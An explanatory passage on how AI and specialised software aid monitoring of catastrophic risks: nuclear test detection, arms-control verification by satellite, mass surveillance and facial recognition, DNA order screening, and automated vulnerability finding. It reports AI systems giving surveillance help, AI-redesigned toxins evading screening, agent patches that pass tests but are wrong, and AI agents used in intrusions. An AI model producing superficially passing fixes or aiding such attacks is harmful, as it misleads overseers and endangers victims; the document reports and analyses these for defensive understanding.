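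Each station records signals without knowing what caused them. Software then has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth built a program called NET-VISA that treats this as a problem in Bayesian statistics. It searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(events) × P(signals | events)

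The first term on the right reflects how often earthquakes and explosions occur in each place. The second reflects how long waves take to travel, how noisy each station is and how likely it is to detect an event of a given size. A station detecting nothing also counts as evidence, since it should have registered a large explosion nearby. In their 2013 paper, the three researchers reported that NET-VISA missed about 60 percent fewer events than the CTBTO's existing software. It also found some events that human analysts had missed.

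The next task is to tell explosions from earthquakes. Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a network on the first waves to arrive from earthquakes and underground nuclear tests. It identified more than 95 percent of the signals in its validation set. It also gave promising results on North Korea's tests, which they had kept out of the training data. Countries have carried out few nuclear tests since the 1990s, so there is little modern data to train on.

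The most striking recent improvement in telling explosions from earthquakes hardly involves AI. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other. Seismologists can summarise the movement at the source in six numbers. In 2025, researchers at the Australian National University published a better statistical method for comparing those numbers with the patterns typical of earthquakes and explosions. The method needs no new sensors or neural network, and it raised the share of 140 known explosions classified correctly from 82 to 99 percent.

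Even so, earthquakes far outnumber nuclear tests. If a classifier examined 30,000 earthquakes a year and mistook 1 percent of them for explosions, it would raise 300 false alarms. Analysts would still have to examine the doubtful cases, and they would not be able to resolve all of them.

One such case became a diplomatic dispute in February 2026. American officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but these events were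 far smaller. Floyd said those data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

Better software might extract a little more information from the two signals. Inspectors on the ground could probably learn much more, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping:

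missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. An error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. More intelligent software would not make the measurements more precise, so inspectors also seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has moved them.

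The cameras produce huge numbers of images, most of which show nothing happening. A specialised network can pick out the few in which a fuel container moves, so inspectors can spend their time on those. The IAEA also compares radar images from successive satellite passes to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites.

Verification depends on access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged ones. The IAEA knew how to measure the uranium, but without access it could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade.

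### Counting weapons without inspectors

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that came into force in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At ten of these, inspectors could choose a missile and have its nose section uncovered. They then counted the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere, by the bumps they made under a cloth or hard cover. The negotiators even specified what equipment inspectors could bring, including "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?*.

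Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, have proposed a way to check similar limits from space. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, call it "cooperative technical means", because each country would actively help the other's satellites to see its weapons. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Both governments promise to keep to New START's limits and not to interfere with each other's satellites. They exchange lists of their weapons and report any changes.
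2. Radar satellites watch the bases. Radar works at night and through cloud, so it can pick up activity that a camera would miss.
3. An algorithm detects, classifies and counts the bombers in the radar images, and flags unusual activity at other sites.
4. When the sky is clear, a sharper optical satellite photographs the aircraft and reads a code painted on each one.
5. Human analysts compare the results with the declared lists.
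6. The inspecting country picks particular missiles and asks the host to open the silo or submarine hatch, or to uncover the re-entry vehicles, while a satellite passes over.
7. A joint commission deals with anything that doesn't match.

Countries can already do much of the counting. Digging one silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, enough to leave a noticeable heap. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2021 independent researchers used satellite images to discover 320 new silos in China. Submarines and bombers are also large, and they are assembled in a few well-known buildings.

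Finding out whether a silo holds a missile is harder. Loading one type of Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours, according to an American estimate from 2000, so satellites would need to pass over more often than every 12 hours to catch the loading. The best commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, and Morić and Korda doubt that this is sharp enough to tell a loaded silo from an empty one. Government satellites can see finer detail. In 2019 Donald Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site on Twitter, and outside analysts worked out that the satellite could resolve details of 10 centimetres or less.

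Remote checks would disturb a base less than a visit does, so countries might accept more of them each year. If the inspecting side picks missiles at random, its chance of finding at least one with too many warheads is about:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of missiles with extra warheads)^(number of checks)

If a country cheated on 40 of its 400 missiles, ten checks would have a 65 percent chance of exposing it, and thirty checks a 96 percent chance. If it cheated on only four, thirty checks would have a 26 percent chance. These figures assume that the host cannot remove the extra warheads before a check, so the inspecting side would choose the missile and the time at short notice.

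Morić and Korda also suggest ways to watch warhead stores, which New START inspectors could not enter. Radar can reveal small changes in the ground by comparing the phase of the reflected waves on two passes. The host could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay heavy chains across them, so that a passing lorry would leave a mark that radar could detect later. Software could then look for unannounced disturbances.

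Most of this work suits specialised systems, with people judging the results. *Sensing the Threat 2026*, published in 2026 by the American think tank SCSP, describes computer vision as proven for detecting changes and monitoring objects, but says that US agencies still rely mainly on human analysts. A general-purpose model could help in step 5 by listing inconsistencies in years of declarations and notifications.

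### Decoys, scarce examples and unexplained alarms

A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy in the same casing. The host country could use an inflatable or a cover to make a silo look full or empty. Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads and could miss small-scale cheating. They think large-scale cheating would be hard to keep up for years, because hidden weapons need storage, guards and transport, all of which leave traces.

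Loading more warheads onto existing missiles is the least visible way to expand a deployed arsenal and among the fastest. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads each on average but have room for eight, and a missile with eight looks the same from outside as one with four. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that filling some of this space could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads over many months. Crews could load bombers sooner, within days or weeks.

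Machine analysis also suffers from a shortage of training images, because each country has only a few types of launcher and bomber and tries to keep outsiders from photographing them closely. A network trained mostly on one country's weapons may do badly on another's, or on a new design. It could fail without warning, as the weather model trained without strong cyclones did. Sara Al-Sayed, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, studies how such bias in training data could distort what governments believe about each other's forces.

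Faked satellite images are another worry. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) began building a test set for software that detects altered images, because good examples were lacking. Their first version has 60 images, half of them altered, which is enough to try out a method but far too few to measure a low error rate.

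An accusation of cheating also has to persuade people who don't use the software. A foreign government will not accept a neural network's score of 0.93 for a base as proof, and the accuser's own government shouldn't either. Commercial satellite images help because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. The software is most useful when it helps analysts find visible evidence in the images that they can show to others.

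### How New START ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on American or Russian strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. Its inspections had paused during the Covid pandemic and never restarted, and in 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine.

| Date | Offer or demand | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | The United States offers a short extension if Russia accepts new verification measures and a freeze on warheads | Russia refuses |
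| Early 2021 | A full five-year extension | Both sides agree |
| February 2023 | Russia sets terms for returning to the treaty: an end to American support for Ukraine, and talks that include Britain and France | The United States withholds its own data in return |
| September 2025 | Russia offers to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification | President Trump says it "sounds like a good idea" but does not take it up |
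| February 2026 | The United States calls for a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and includes China | Russia wants better relations first, and China refuses to join |

The United States and Russia may also have reached an informal understanding to keep to the limits for a while. News reports described talks about this in Abu Dhabi, but a senior American official said he knew of no such agreement. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did.

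Each side has since blamed the other or waited. In July, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva told the state news agency Sputnik (2026, *New START Treaty Not Extended*) that the treaty was not extended because of Washington's attitude to its own nuclear capability. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*) reported that the two countries were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

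Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient", because their countries have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010. As of December, negotiations on limits had not begun.

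Better monitoring would probably not have saved the treaty. Russia suspended it over Ukraine, and the American government said it let the treaty lapse because it wanted a broader deal. Satellites and other intelligence were also good enough to rule out a large violation and raise doubts about a small one. Years after the last inspection, the American government judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but suspected that it had slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

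It is less clear whether better monitoring would have saved the 2020 offer. The United States wanted a freeze on warheads, including many that inspectors had never been able to count. It still wants to limit Russia's 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, most of which are probably in storage. A reliable way to monitor warheads without entering storage bunkers might have made the freeze easier to accept, but Russia would still have had to want the deal.

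Monitoring is useful even without a treaty. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates will become less precise without inspections, and that cautious commanders will then ask for more weapons. Remote sensing with good software could make those estimates more precise and weaken the case for building more weapons.

### When verification decided what a treaty could cover

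The history of test bans is the best reason to think technology sometimes matters more than this. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspectors, who might also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive checks. Countries went on testing underground for decades. If the Australian method and a modern seismic network had existed in 1963, the gap between three and seven inspections might have mattered much less.

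Satellites also helped verify limits on missiles. A presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, notes that by June 1964 American spy satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet missile complexes then in existence. It concludes that satellites made it possible to verify the treaties of the 1970s but did not cause the political decisions behind them. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the 1979 SALT II agreement until 1986 without on-site inspections, although the US Senate never ratified it.

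Still, Daley points out that neither three nor seven was a scientific result. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, which depends on how much it wants the agreement. Governments also agreed to the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, although Conover (2026), in *A shoebox-sized satellite could expose hidden nuclear weapons in space*, writes that nobody has ever had a good way to check. Poor verification can block a treaty that both sides want, but solving that problem does not guarantee that a treaty takes effect. The 1996 test ban has had a worldwide monitoring network for decades and is still not in force.

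Political openings can be short, and the sensors, software and procedures for verification take years to develop and test, so it makes sense to start before governments are ready to use them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws this lesson from nuclear history for people who want to verify agreements on AI itself.

More capable AI could also make governments less willing to cooperate. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also show an enemy what to attack. Morić and Korda answer that satellites can see only a limited amount from orbit. That limit is less reassuring if a superintelligence can combine years of satellite images to locate mobile missiles, which a country keeps moving so that they would survive a first strike. For checks on the ground, engineers have worked on devices that measure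 a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only a green or red light, a function limited enough for a host country to accept.

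## Surveillance to prevent mass-casualty attacks

Satellites can count a government's missile silos, but they cannot find a few people preparing an attack in a private laboratory. Ord rates engineered pandemics among the largest dangers, and a small group might one day be able to start one. The police could stop such a group only if they noticed its preparations. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would follow if the police had to reliably detect such preparations by anyone on Earth.

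### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people in every large population would have used the bomb.

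According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

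He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than an existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
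|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by causing destruction | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Probably not, and it might make war worse |
| 2b | Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Much more severe global warming | Seldom, since governments can punish polluters afterwards |
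| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | No, because nobody intends any harm |

Universal surveillance therefore mainly addresses the first type. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

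### A camera round every neck

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" thought experiment, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, the video goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

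Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose and does not simply recommend the system. The paper "offers no judgment" on whether the arguments for stronger surveillance and global government outweigh those against, and claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour. Critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attacks the idea, but its author conceded in the comments that some of the essay's wording had made Bostrom sound more committed than he is.

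The system would need AI for two different jobs. One is recognising objects and movements, which is specialised work and would have to be cheap. If a general-purpose model turned each wearer's video and sound into 100 tokens a second for 16 hours a day, at 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $210 per person a year, already more than Bostrom's figure for the whole system. A practical design would use small networks to discard nearly everything and pass on only the unusual moments.

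Judging what someone intends is much harder. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may use the same equipment and make the same movements. Developers would also have very few real plots to train the software on, so it would be working out of distribution in the cases that matter, like the weather model trained without any strong cyclones. Plotters would also learn what sets off the alarm and avoid it.

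### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting a mass-casualty attack. The system catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Then:

share of alarms that are true = plotters caught / (plotters caught + innocent people flagged)

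= 792 / (792 + 8,000,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000

Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This system would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each real plotter.

A second stage could examine each flagged person more closely. The table shows how the results change as this stage clears a larger share of the innocent people flagged, assuming it recognises 95 percent of the real plotters among them.

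| System | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | True alarms | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 792 | 8,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| Second stage clears 99% of the innocent | 752 | 80,000 | 1 in 107 | 48 |
| Second stage clears 99.9% | 752 | 8,000 | 1 in 12 | 48 |
| Second stage clears 99.99% | 752 | 800 | About 1 in 2 | 48 |

General-purpose models could help most at this second stage. A specialised network may detect that someone has bought a fermenter. A general model could use the person's job history, earlier purchases and messages to infer that they brew beer. This doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require evidence that the first stage didn't use. If the second stage relies on the same video and assumptions, it will repeat many of the same mistakes.

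Bostrom also suggests a human version, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised video and the authorities see it if at least 10 vote to investigate. Reviewing 8 million alarms this way would take 800 million viewings. The result would also depend heavily on the citizens' error rate. If each citizen wrongly voted to investigate an innocent person 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the authorities would see about 3 percent of the videos of innocent people. If the error rate were 10 percent, they would see more than half.

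The calculation so far is for one judgement per person. Judging everyone daily at the same error rate would produce 8 million false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take about 330,000 full-time staff. The world could afford to employ that many people, so the false alarms are mainly a danger if police act before anyone has checked them.

The missed plotters are a worse problem. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five moderately skilled people working for a year could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Even 8 missed plotters would be too many against that threat, and the second stage raises the number missed to 48.

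### What police systems have achieved

Live facial recognition is the closest thing to mass monitoring that has published results. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of people on a watchlist. The newest large trial ended in Western Australia on 31 October 2026. Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts and 122 arrests.

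Nine of the alerts were wrong. The police divide this by the number of faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065 percent. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 3 percent, which better describes the risk that an officer approaches the wrong person. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes the police's calculation. Neither figure measures how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

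This is far better than the imaginary system above, partly because people on the watchlist were much more common than plotters. About 1 face in 5,000 set off a correct alert, while the calculation assumed that only 1 person in 10 million was a plotter. With the Australian rate of false matches, a system scanning 8 billion people would still flag about 52,000 innocent people. If it caught 792 plotters, 1 alarm in 67 would be correct. But face matching finds only people the police already suspect, and a first-time attacker would not be on the list.

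At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, about 2,300 of the 2,470 alerts from South Wales Police's facial recognition system were wrong. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* describes a steep fall in false alerts since then.

The usefulness of live facial recognition varies more. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), London's Metropolitan Police credits the technology with 962 arrests in a year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in the London borough of Croydon led to 173 arrests among 470,000 passers-by. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. Big Brother Watch objects, in *responds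 to the Metropolitan Police’s 2025 live facial recognition report* (2025), that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest.

The errors may also affect black people disproportionately. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that 8 of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts, from more than 3 million faces scanned, involved black people. The force calls the imbalance statistically insignificant, which is doubtful because even if half the people scanned had been black, chance would produce 8 or more out of 10 only about 5 percent of the time.

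Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes. The Metropolitan Police says trained officers review every alert, and that none of its 12 false alerts in one year led to an arrest (*Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). Review has worked less well when detectives search a database for a face from a crime scene. An official inspection found that some British investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, reportedly made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). Human review is useful only if the reviewers look for evidence beyond the match.

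Predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, has weaker results. In trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, published in 2015, an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols based on its predictions reduced crime by about 7 percent. Some of the researchers had a stake in the company selling the algorithm. The news site The Markup examined 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime.

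Predicting people's behaviour went no better in Chicago. In 2013 the city's police listed 426 residents whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The research organisation RAND found that being on the list made them no less likely to be shot, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Mass-casualty plots are too rare to supply as much training data as burglaries and shootings do.

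### General-purpose models as watchers

The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program tried to find terrorists by their behaviour alone, scoring 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan on their phone records (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*). Leaked slides gave a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent at a setting that missed half of the real targets, which amounts to 99,000 false alarms among 55 million people. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who travelled to interview militants. A language model that could read his published work would probably have attributed his phone's movements to his reporting.

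The same ability would help a government look for dissidents. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, and it gave substantive guidance on 33. Some were for things with legitimate uses, such as a facial recognition system with several cameras. Hussain chose the requests to illustrate what ChatGPT might produce, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT helps people who ask, or whether they could build a working system.

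Evidence suggests that general-purpose models are already making surveillance easier to set up. There is much less evidence that they can identify someone planning an attack. Researchers could test a model on invented cases, but there are too few real cases to measure how often it would judge a dangerous person harmless.

### Watching chokepoints instead

Many attacks require something hard to obtain, and governments can monitor access to it instead of monitoring everyone. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium are the best-established example. For engineered pathogens, a promising target for monitoring is synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA for everyone, so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines.

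Many synthetic DNA providers already screen their orders. Software compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. The software is specialised, and much of it uses no machine learning. A general-purpose model could help the employee by checking the customer's employer, publications and earlier orders.

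Screening also means a much higher proportion of plotters among the people checked. Suppose 100,000 people order synthetic DNA and 10 of them are plotters. With the same error rates as before, the system would flag about 100 innocent customers and 10 plotters, so 1 alarm in 11 would be true instead of 1 in 10,000. The innocent customers would have to answer some questions about their work, but screening would not require filming their homes.

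The present screening system has large gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that when they tested 38 providers, 36 sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software often missed them. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Both problems have fairly ordinary remedies, such as requiring every provider to screen, sharing information about suspicious orders and updating the software. Desktop synthesis machines will need similar checks built in.

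A bomb that could be made from glass, metal and a battery would have no chokepoint to control, and Bostrom warns that targeted measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. His general solution is universal surveillance, but a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could give attackers a refuge, so it would also need a global authority able to overrule that country. Surveillance would also do little against an attack by a government, because the government would control the monitoring.

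### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

The main objection to universal surveillance is that it could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Tyrannies have usually ended because people organised in secret, soldiers refused orders or rivals plotted against the ruler. A system able to detect every bomb plot could also detect all of these. If AI did most of the watching, the ruler would depend on fewer people who might refuse to take part. If the system covered the whole world, no free country would be left to help the opposition.

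Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, so surveillance that halved it would remove about 1.7 percentage points of risk. If the same surveillance raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than that, it would make humanity less safe. Nobody can estimate either effect precisely, but targeted screening could achieve some of the same reduction with much less danger of tyranny.

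Bostrom takes this danger seriously. He notes that a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, so governments would have to build the system beforehand, even if they left it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on. He argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. But the carefully built system could still fall into the wrong hands during that panic.

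He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Some of the methods already exist, such as private set intersection, which lets two organisations find the entries that appear in both their databases without revealing the rest. Police could use it to find a phone that was near several crime scenes without learning who owned the other phones. The Western Australian trial had a simpler safeguard. Police say the system blurred and deleted the faces of people who were not on the list.

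Critics reply that such methods can lead to more surveillance. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, accept that the cryptography works, but argue that it lets organisations combine data they could not otherwise have shared while complying with data protection law. Google and Mastercard, for example, used encrypted matching to combine information about their customers. The people in the data remain hidden from outsiders, but the organisation can still use what it learns to influence them. Similarly, encryption could stop a police officer from browsing everyone's messages, but a government could still use the system to get a list of protest organisers.

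Safeguards also depend on the people who run them. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance or policing in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found weak human oversight and gaps in regulation under both democratic and authoritarian governments. Splitting a system between several organisations did not reliably help, because it could leave none of them clearly responsible.

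Requiring several bodies to agree works best when those bodies are independent, but a government intent on staying in power would try to take them over. Citizens could protect themselves by keeping the ability to shut the system down. But a system meant to stop every attack must be very hard to shut down, or plotters would disable it before attacking.

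## Defending computer systems with general-purpose models

Hackers could attack any system that screens DNA orders or watches for plotters. A cyberattack could also make another disaster worse, for instance by shutting down hospitals and power stations during a pandemic, though cyberattacks are not in Ord's table of existential hazards and none so far has come close to being one. Computer security is the strongest case for general-purpose models because they do much of the central work there, whereas against asteroids and storms they mostly assist specialised systems.

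### How tools find software flaws

A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers did not intend, such as reveal private files. Programmers have used automatic tools for decades to look for these flaws.

| Tool | What it does | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records any crashes | Code that runs only if the input has a precise form |
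| Static analyser | Searches the code for patterns of known mistakes without running it | False alarms, and mistakes that fit no pattern |
| Symbolic execution | Works out what an input must contain to reach a given point in the code | Large programs, which have too many possible paths |
| Language model | Reads the code for what it is meant to do, then writes tests and fixes | Long exact calculations, and fixes that only look right |

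Suppose part of a program runs only when four bytes of the input have one exact value. A fuzzer guessing at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance on each try, so at 1,000 tries a second it would need about 50 days on average. With eight bytes it would need nearly 600 million years. Modern fuzzers can get past simple checks like this, but they still get stuck on compressed data and complicated file formats. A language model can read the code to work out what the input has to look like, then write a short script to produce it.

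Fully automated detection and patching of software flaws is older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held what it called the first all-machine hacking tournament (DARPA, 2016). The competing systems used fuzzing and symbolic execution to find and patch flaws, but they worked on simplified programs built for the contest. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes these systems as rigid and highly engineered.

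### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help, looking for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

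DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, such as a demonstration of a flaw, a patch or a verdict on a bug report. The cost per patched flaw was much higher. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single system would probably cost less per flaw, because the seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

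All seven systems combined language models with older tools. To separate their contributions, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran fuzzing alone on the same programs. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in programs written in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs usually have to meet stricter rules. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit most of this advantage to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that pointed the system to a recent change in the code, which left much less code to search.

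Patching was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. Experts examined the patches that had passed every automatic test and judged 38 percent of Claude Code's and 46 percent of the other agent's to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Two of the best contest systems still got 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at programming, but checking patches remains a problem because a test suite detects only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

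The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched. DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for securing other important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Defenders in 2026

AI is helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever, according to Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Linux runs most of the world's servers, but the count doesn't show how much safer it has become, because nobody knows how many flaws are left.

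AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a test with no planted flaw. The test measured the ability to attack, but a model that can find a way into a network can also show the network's owners what to fix.

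In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model scored about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Restricted access therefore gives defenders a head start of roughly half a year. That may be enough for a phone that updates itself overnight, but it is not enough for a hospital scanner or a power station controller that its owner expects to run untouched for a decade.

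Even phones and browsers are exposed until fixes reach users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open model produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already written the fixes, but these had not yet reached users.

### Attacks with the same models

For much of 2026, officials expected a surge in AI-assisted attacks but had not yet seen one. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools originally made to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The results ranged from outages to full control of a victim's systems. In one case, an agent with only rudimentary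 instructions took 90 minutes to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

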